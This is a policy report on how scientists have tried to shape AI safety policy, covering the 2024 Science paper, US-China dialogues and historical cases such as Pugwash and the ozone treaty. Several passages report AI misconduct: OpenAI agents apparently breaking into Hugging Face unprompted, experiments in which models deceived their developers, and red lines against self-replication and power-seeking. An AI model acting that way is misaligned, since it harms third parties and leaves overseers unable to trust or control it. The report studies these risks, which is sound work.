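Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, circulated as a preprint in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Four of the 25 researchers worked at Chinese universities.

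*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) has attracted plenty of academic attention, with 232 citations recorded on its Hebrew University page. Its recommendations have had mixed results.

| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | No developer is known to have met it |
| "If-then" commitments: safeguards that a company will adopt if its models reach a dangerous level of ability | Twelve companies had policies of this kind by December 2025, though Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause |
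| A legal requirement to give outside auditors deep access from the start of development | Anthropic and OpenAI admit some evaluators voluntarily |
| Government power to halt development of dangerous models | Amodei asked the US Congress for a power to block unsafe models in November 2026 |

The if-then commitments that look like the paper's greatest success were already spreading when the paper supported them. The first company had piloted such a policy a month before the preprint. The embedded evaluators came later, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind. The paper could have made the idea familiar, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

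The request for a third of the budget would be the easiest to credit to the paper if a company met it, because the number is so specific, but it would also be difficult to verify. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a hypothetical company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety therefore gets one-eleventh of the computing power used for research. To raise that share to a third without taking anything from customers, the company would have to move about 13 percentage points of its total computing power from capability research to safety research.

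A company could also relabel some capability research as safety research. Training on human feedback, for example, could count as either. Unless there is an agreed definition and an auditor to apply it, a developer could claim to have reached a third without changing its work.

Meeting the target might still substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, a company developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing one. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Gan assumes both the 75% figure and the benefit of safety research, so the result shows only that such a shift could be worthwhile under plausible conditions.

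### Academics and company scientists on an intelligence explosion

More than two years after the *Science* paper, seven of its authors helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which considered whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The 22 authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. All three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

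The argument starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at research act like extra research staff and help produce better AI systems, which add to the staff again. But new ideas also become harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarise the balance between these effects in a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays at the same rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

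Computing power could also limit progress, because experiments need it and it may not grow as quickly as the AI workforce. So could large training runs, which can take three months however clever the researchers are. The paper describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and has no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Much of the missing data exists only inside the companies. An academic without contacts there could have made the theoretical argument but would have found it harder to know which data to ask for.

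Chan and colleagues urge governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, prepare ways to slow or direct that automation, and plan for its consequences. They suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. California and New York have passed laws that require some reporting, but Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or do not specify what to report.

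The 2026 paper is worded more softly than the 2024 *Science* paper, which said that regulators "can and should require" access for auditors. The 2026 paper said that policymakers "should consider" requiring it. The company scientists may have insisted on milder language, or the group may have been less sure what to recommend for an event that might never happen. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, although Chinese and Western scientists had continued to issue joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

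*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported on the paper on 28 September, a day before the heads of several companies signed the White House accord. The paper probably did not cause the accord, which must have been negotiated earlier. Nor did it lead to Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit embedded evaluators, which both companies had made two weeks before. Anthropic had also already published an estimate of the share of its research done by AI. The best test of the paper's influence will be whether a developer starts to publish a figure requested in the paper that no company had reported before, such as the split between staff, experiments and AI labour.

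### Agreements that bind nobody

Sceptics can reasonably object that a company can send a scientist to Singapore, take credit for cooperating and carry on as before. The Singapore Consensus also looked for areas of mutual interest, in which companies could share research without giving up much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Agreement on such subjects is weak evidence that a company would delay a profitable model. Stuart Russell, who signed the *Science* paper and sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Consensus, stressed in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the *Science* paper called for strict government regulation rather than voluntary codes written by industry.

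Scientists at OpenAI and Huawei probably could not have signed the Consensus if it had committed their employers to anything. Even a non-binding agreement can sometimes change what companies do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that face a moderate danger may settle on either racing or holding back. Holding back may become easier if each learns that the other's senior scientists see the same danger. This could influence a company that fears its rivals but would accept a limit that applied to everyone, though not one that would rather race whatever its rivals did.

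Voluntary promises sometimes produce action. Most of the companies that promised safety policies in Seoul or later have published them, and because they had promised a specific document, anyone could see which of them had failed to produce it. The Singapore Consensus contains no comparably specific commitments for companies. Its 2026 summary of priorities for policymakers lists research topics in seven policy areas, but no funding amounts, deadlines or responsible organisations.

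One of those topics could eventually make agreements more credible. The Consensus calls for mechanisms built into computer hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Until those exist, the organisers could at least press funders and companies to act on the list. The Consensus has appeared two years running, and a third edition could report how much money each of the 2026 priorities had received and which developers had adopted the methods already available.

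## Scientific contacts between China and the West

Staff from OpenAI and Huawei both contributed to the Singapore Consensus, although their companies compete and their governments distrust each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The two governments talk much less than their researchers do. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, then held no further AI safety dialogue for about two years.

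Experts outside government kept meeting in the meantime, in what diplomats call unofficial or Track 2 dialogues. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that helped write the Singapore Consensus, counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Most are private. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who joined several in China in the summer of 2026, said that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Privacy also makes the dialogues hard to study. The best-known exception is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants publish what they agree on.

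### Four meetings and their statements

The Dialogues bring together senior scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the 19 people named on the first statement.

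| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety; register the most capable models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before deployment, and red lines that other countries can verify |

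The Beijing red lines are the most specific. Under them, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. No system should act to gain undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

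Even these leave room for argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which looks very close to the line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on how much damage counts as serious, which the scientists did not define.

In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. They wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that they suggested penalties, such as denying market access to those who break global standards. They also asked for research that would let one country check another's claims. By the Shanghai meeting they could cite experiments in which models had deceived their developers, a worry that had been mostly theoretical in 2023.

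The signers resemble Haas's epistemic community more closely than AI researchers in general do, because they have publicly agreed on both the danger and the remedy. But people who doubt that AI could escape human control have little reason to attend the meetings, so a government cannot learn from these statements what most of its scientists think.

### Whether the language reached Chinese policy

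Xi Jinping often talks about AI in similar terms. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards at the White House in September 2026. When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

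In September 2021, two years before the Oxford meeting, China's official ethical norms for AI already required that AI always remain under human control. So the scientists did not give Chinese leaders this wording, though they may have encouraged the leaders to keep using it.

The Shanghai dialogue also came too late to account for the global plan for AI governance that organisers released at the Chinese government's main AI conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes strong central government backing for the conference, which opened in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue ended. Officials must have finished most of the plan before the scientists published their statement.

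After the Venice statement called for emergency planning, a Chinese standards body issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. The timing is consistent with the statement having influenced the guidelines, but the details don't match well. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines only briefly mention the risks of frontier AI, which were the scientists' main concern. Countries plan for emergencies in every major industry, so the similarity doesn't show that the statement influenced the guidelines.

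Among developers, the strongest candidate for such influence is a risk framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for levels of danger that a developer must not allow and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The term "red lines" and several of the dangers match the Beijing statement. But Western companies' safety policies also set thresholds and cover many of the same dangers, so the laboratory could have copied those instead. Drafts of the framework might show which source it used. The voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024 are even harder to attribute, because companies had made similar promises in Seoul in May of that year.

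Chinese institutions also appear to have heard the argument without accepting all of it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of highly capable AI, but called this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Other institutions have moved closer to the scientists' position. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the main AI standards body set up a safety working group, and that a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark. Neither development can be traced to the Dialogues.

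The Chinese government may have other reasons to use the language of safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts built with state support. It concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, while its immediate priority was economic growth. Chinese scientists who want to work on safety can use the government's interest in those discussions to get official support. But a government that mainly wants to be included can talk about safety without requiring anything of its companies.

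### More papers, but patchy reporting

Concordia AI also tracks what Chinese researchers and companies do. In spring 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers on frontier safety a month and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial share of them. The 2026 edition found that monthly output rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year.

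Five out of ten is low, given that a company needed to publish only one result with one model to be counted. If papers alone changed companies' behavior quickly, such a large increase in papers should have led more companies to publish results. A developer can read a paper on dangerous biological knowledge, agree with it, and still release its next model without reporting anything about biology.

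The two figures don't show that publication has no effect, though. They include no earlier count for the companies, and if only two of the ten had reported results a year earlier, five would be rapid progress. Companies may also need more than ten months to turn a research method into a routine test, and some may run tests without reporting them. The rise in papers isn't necessarily a shift towards safety, because Chinese AI research as a whole may have grown too.

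A better study would follow the ten companies for several years and record when each one hired safety researchers, when its staff first wrote or cited safety papers, and when it first reported a test. If companies with more safety specialists started reporting sooner after a method appeared, that would fit the theory of absorptive capacity and suggest that training people for these companies would do more than publishing another paper.

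Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test the models without waiting for the companies to report. In 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that nobody independently verifies them. The platform allows comparison of a company that reports nothing with its rivals, and could create public pressure, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to do. Concordia AI presented a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

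### The fear of helping a rival

The most serious objection to joint safety research is that it could make a rival's AI more capable. Some safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also improve the product. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can really do, but it also improves the model's answers. An American who taught either method to a Chinese colleague would help make Chinese models more capable as well as safer.

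Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint work. It could advance AI everywhere, including in dangerous directions. It could help the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, as when researchers who study how a model might attack a power grid must describe the grid's weaknesses. A partner could also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

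American hawks argue more broadly that the United States is ahead, China is close enough to catch up, and nearly any exchange helps the follower. In 2024, Republicans on two House committees argued that hundreds of millions of dollars in federal research money had helped China's technology and military through academic partnerships. The Trump administration has since accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology by training their models on the answers of leading American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

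Hawks also doubt that China would keep a promise. They can cite its 2015 agreement with the United States not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Many people in China are just as suspicious of the United States. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see a proposed deal on AI as a covert attempt to contain China's rise.

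The worry about leaks is strongest for knowledge that companies keep secret, such as how to draw out a model's full abilities. It hardly applies to the International Dialogues, whose statements contain no technical methods, or to published papers, which Chinese engineers can read anyway. The worry about broken promises is a good reason to develop ways to check whether promises are kept.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), written by former officials, argues that safety talks also benefit the United States by giving Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. And if Chinese models are as dangerous as Bessent says, Americans would benefit if their developers made them safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental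 explosion would have threatened both countries. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

### Research that is safer to share

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas to find safety research that rivals could share without giving much else away.

| Area | Main risk of working together | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Inspectors see sensitive equipment; a partner hides a backdoor in the tools | Easier |
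| Shared protocols and best practices | A country bends the standard in its own favour | Easier |
| Shared computing power and software | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations of models | Testers reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities, or secrets about weapons and cyberattacks | Harder |

Verification scores well because it confirms something a country has already declared. If China says it used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, an inspector with the right tool learns whether that is true, and ideally nothing else. By contrast, an evaluator who tests the same model learns what it can do, which its developer may not have known. The Open Skies Treaty limited what inspectors could learn in a similar way, by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution.

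The remaining danger is a backdoor that would let a country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Universities are well suited to this because they can publish the design and let experts on both sides try to break it. A working tool would also help companies and states that are reluctant because they fear their rivals.

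Protocols are even easier to share, because they mostly record what everyone already knows. For example, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident. The risks of cooperation vary within each area, however. Evaluating a model for biased answers reveals little of military value, so Bucknall and colleagues do not want rivals to avoid cooperating on evaluations altogether.

These are reasoned judgements, and the paper does not count cases in which joint safety research leaked capability or weigh the risks against the benefits. Some of its 22 contributors have a stake in cooperation: two worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, and Bengio has signed its statements. The paper's distinction between confirming a claim and discovering something new doesn't depend on who made it, but a hawk might reasonably give the same risks more weight.

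### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, announced that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. They linked to a government database that covered many more organisations than the law required them to exclude, including major Chinese technology companies. The rule nearly disrupted far more contact between Chinese and Western researchers than any dialogue provides.

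Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and some researchers refused to review papers. The organisers apologised and narrowed the rule within days. But the China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, had already said it would stop paying for Chinese researchers to attend the 2026 conference, and it did not reverse that decision after the rule was narrowed.

No government had ordered the wider ban. The organisers had apparently been too cautious about the law, as Felstead feared companies would be about antitrust. The quick reversal shows that Chinese researchers had influence over an institution that depends on their papers and reviews. The funding decision shows how easily a dispute can continue after its cause has been removed.

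Its effect on the December conference should be visible in the shares of papers and attendees from Chinese institutions. Lost travel money should affect attendance more than submissions. Both shares would need comparing with those at other large AI conferences in the same year, because visa problems and the growth of Chinese research also affect them. A fall in attendance alone would still matter for safety, since researchers who stay home can read each other's papers but are less likely to start a joint project.

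### The official dialogue of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although they had discussed AI in Geneva two years before.

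At the White House later that week, the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These topics overlap with the Beijing red lines, but they overlap just as much with the companies' own safety policies and the summer's news, so the overlap is not evidence that the scientists influenced the list.

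The plans include both easier and harder subjects by Bucknall and colleagues' standards. An incident channel needs little more than a shared definition and a protocol. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A detailed exchange could reveal how each side draws out dangerous abilities.

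Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought technical staff might operate it through existing safety institutions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said that September's limited results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. A hotline can also go unanswered, as happened when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023 and the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's crisis-line call to his counterpart.

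It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards he singled out an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but this was not a working session on AI risks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

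The best evidence that unofficial talks can lead to official ones comes from earlier agreements. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that this was possible only because of years of quiet discussion. He was in a position to know, but participants may overrate their own meetings, and he did not say how the idea reached the presidents.

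Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave a fuller, first-hand account of another case. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about the level and subjects of future talks. They then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and the presidents agreed to resume military contacts in 2023. The outside experts helped, but the American government already wanted an agreement and used them to explore it, so the case is not evidence that experts can persuade a reluctant government.

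Nobody appears to have made a similar claim for the 2026 dialogue. Unofficial talks on AI were frequent in the months before it and covered some of the same risks. The news about Hugging Face also covered some of them, and it gave both governments a reason to want an incident channel regardless of any contact between their scientists.

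## Historical cases of scientists influencing reluctant firms and states

Nobody outside government can yet read the records behind the 2026 dialogue on AI, but historians and political scientists have had archives, memoirs and retired officials to consult on older cases. Four of these are useful for comparison: scientists' attempts to restrain missile defences, ozone-destroying chemicals, genetic engineering and biological weapons. The scientists at least partly succeeded in the first three cases and failed in the fourth.

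### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Several influential Soviet scientists saw no reason to limit them. The Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it expected an American attack, and these missiles would have helped it survive the retaliation.

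American scientists had come to think that such defences would make both countries less safe. If one country built them, the other's cheapest response would be to add enough warheads to overwhelm them. Defences would also give an advantage to whichever country attacked first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 1,000 warheads and defences that can stop 200. A surprise attack that destroys 800 of the victim's warheads leaves 200 for retaliation, all of which the attacker can stop. Without defences, the attacker would have to expect 200 nuclear explosions on its territory.

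Because two armed states had never fought a nuclear war, leaders had to rely on theories like this one. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that a network of American experts developed these theories and played a key role in turning them into an international understanding of arms control. Some members were close to power. Participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960 included McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, who both later served as national security adviser.

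The ideas reached Soviet scientists partly through the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought scientists from both sides together since 1957. Much of the evidence comes from Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a history that disputes the common view that such networks had negligible influence. Rani checked his argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who had met him before and after those meetings credited them with the change. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, heard the argument in 1964 and then helped persuade their government.

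In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two defended areas, later reduced to one. That September, Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 15 years of Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes the report's claim that governments had used several Pugwash proposals in working out treaties, including the ABM Treaty. The report is valuable evidence because it is a Soviet document from the year the treaty was signed, but Millionshchikov was a leading participant in the movement he was describing.

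Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with the United States, and by 1972 they may have decided that missile defences would not work, in which case they would lose little by giving them up. American officials had also made the scientists' argument to them directly. Kaufman (1994), in *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*, explains the treaty through the struggle between civilian leaders and the armed forces, in which civilians could force a change once they had a "policy handle", a way to redefine the issue so that it no longer belonged to the military alone.

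Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, the leaders' advisers had all given up on the technology, so the scientists made no difference. In the other, some optimism remained and the scientists' influence was decisive. That seems fair given the thin evidence. The meetings very probably changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, but few records show what those scientists then told their leaders. Kaufman's explanation is also compatible with the scientists having had some influence, because civilians could have used an argument about strategic stability against the generals.

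The treaty probably had little direct effect on the danger. The Soviet Union kept adding warheads after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. Rani thinks the treaty did more good by making later negotiations easier.

### The ozone layer and DuPont

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

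DuPont asked politicians to wait two or three years for better evidence and helped pay academics to collect it. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces what the company did over the next 14 years.

| Date | Science and regulation | DuPont |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis; makers of consumer products start to drop CFCs from spray cans | Opposes regulation, but promises to stop production if credible research shows a significant threat |
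| 1980 | US regulators propose wider limits after a forecast of 16% ozone loss | Helps found an industry lobby |
| 1982–83 | New reports forecast a loss of only 2–4% | Has stopped funding its research on substitutes |
| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | Continues production |
| 1986 | DuPont's own scientists conclude that growing production would seriously deplete ozone | Supports international limits in September |
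| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves production by 2000 | Supports the protocol, but sees no need for immediate cuts |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports that ozone has already declined over the northern hemisphere | Announces a complete phase-out within a week |

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) gives the main credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who collected the evidence, took it to governments and CFC makers, and helped them write their policies. DuPont was well prepared to understand the evidence because it had hired an atmospheric scientist, Mac McFarland, in the early 1980s. He helped carry out the 1986 assessment and was the only industry member of the 1988 panel. As soon as the panel reported, he and a colleague recommended cutting production. This is close to what the theory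 of absorptive capacity predicts, although McFarland's advice also suited his employer.

Replacing CFCs suited DuPont because the two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At one stage it planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with one family of substitutes. If it sold 40% of the old volume at five times the old price, its revenue from these products would double. Few competitors had the engineering skill to make these substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers that had first opposed an ozone treaty soon competed for the new market.

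However, profit alone does not explain when DuPont changed its policy. The company had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay for them while they could still buy cheap CFCs. The substitutes would become profitable only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, which they did because of the science. DuPont's CFC business had been weak for about a decade when the company changed its policy, about a year and a half after the discovery of the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political concern, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

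DuPont also wanted any limits to apply to its rivals. When the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, European companies kept selling them, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

A DuPont executive later testified that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but the company had already turned to substitutes in 1986. Its 1970s promise had committed it to little, because DuPont decided which research was credible and which threats were significant. Frontier developers' safety policies have the same weakness when a developer judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

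### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the third case, the scientists themselves were the reluctant party. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and many were eager to use the technique. Others worried that a modified microbe could escape and infect people.

In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium.

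About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most agreed to end the moratorium and allow the research under strict rules, with tighter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, adopted many of these principles in its guidelines of June 1976. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in later years as researchers gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

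The scientists who set the rules therefore also had to obey them. They knew which experiments were risky and which precautions a laboratory could manage, but they also had an interest in continuing their work. The Asilomar meeting was partly closed, and the organisers invited few people from outside the field. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society objects that Asilomar has become a "near-mythic" model in which scientists govern themselves and the public merely acquiesces. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) is more favourable, treating the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

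The guidelines were not especially lenient. LeRoy Walters served on the NIH committee that oversaw them and wrote the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. In the foreword, he estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, which made it hard to relax rules that had turned out to be unnecessary.

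Walters also explains that researchers were likely to comply because the NIH and the National Science Foundation, another federal agency, paid for most of this work in the United States, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose that money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and for three years made it harder for him to win new ones.

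Money explains the moratorium less well, because scientists observed it before the guidelines existed. It was also easier to obey because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Fear of outside regulation probably helped later. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. Congress was also considering new laws. These pressures mostly came after Asilomar, but they gave biologists a good reason to accept the guidelines.

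The funders had much less power over companies. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee voluntarily. Companies have since become much more important in this kind of research. Walters notes that between 1986 and 1995, industry spending on US health research tripled to $18.6 billion, while federal spending roughly doubled to $13.4 billion.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

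The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued to develop them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not confirm the cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

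Soviet and Western scientists had plenty of contact during this period. Millionshchikov's 1972 report lists the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that came out of Pugwash proposals. If he was right, the scientists helped to produce the treaty. His own government still went on to break it, so a signature is poor evidence that a state has changed its conduct.

Some Soviet biologists had much to gain from the biological weapons programme, because their government had been hostile to genetics for decades and their field had fallen far behind the West. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts that molecular biologists agreed to create biological weapons in return for much more money for their laboratories. Soviet scientists also attended Asilomar, where they "played dumb" and encouraged the belief that Soviet science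 was backward. Their private intentions are hard to establish, but none of the other attendees seems to have guessed what their Soviet colleagues were working on.

The case is mainly evidence about detection. Western scientists did not know the programme existed, so its survival does not show that they would have failed to persuade anyone to end it. Soviet leaders may also have suspected that the United States was cheating, and the convention had no inspectors to reassure them. The case does show that friendly contact between scientists is not enough to reveal what a state wants to hide, particularly when the visiting scientists depend on that state for funding.

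### What the successful cases had in common

Five conditions might explain why scientists succeeded in some of these cases: measurable harm; a substitute, meaning another acceptable way for the reluctant party to get what it wants; a small number of actors who need to agree; scientists' access to the people who decide; and a way for others to check whether everyone complies.

| Condition | Missile defence | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Soviet biological weapons | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
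|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | No, the argument was theoretical | Yes, especially after 1985 | No, the harm was hypothetical | No, the programme was secret | Partly |
| Available substitute | Yes, deterrence with offensive missiles | Yes, but more expensive | Yes, the same research under containment | Partly: the state had nuclear weapons, but the biologists had no comparable funding | Partly |
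| Few actors | Yes, two states | Yes, fewer than six major producers | Many laboratories, but few funders | Yes, one state | Mostly |
| Access to decision-makers | Yes | Yes | Yes, the scientists drafted the rules | Yes for Soviet biologists, who benefited from the programme | In companies more than in governments |
| Means of checking | Yes, satellites could see missile sites | Yes, through production reports and air samples | Partly, through funders and public committees | No | Very limited |

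A measurable harm was not essential, because scientists won limits on missile defences and risky DNA experiments without one. Access and a small number of actors were not enough, since the Soviet programme had both. A means of checking was the only condition at least partly present in all three successes and absent from the failure.

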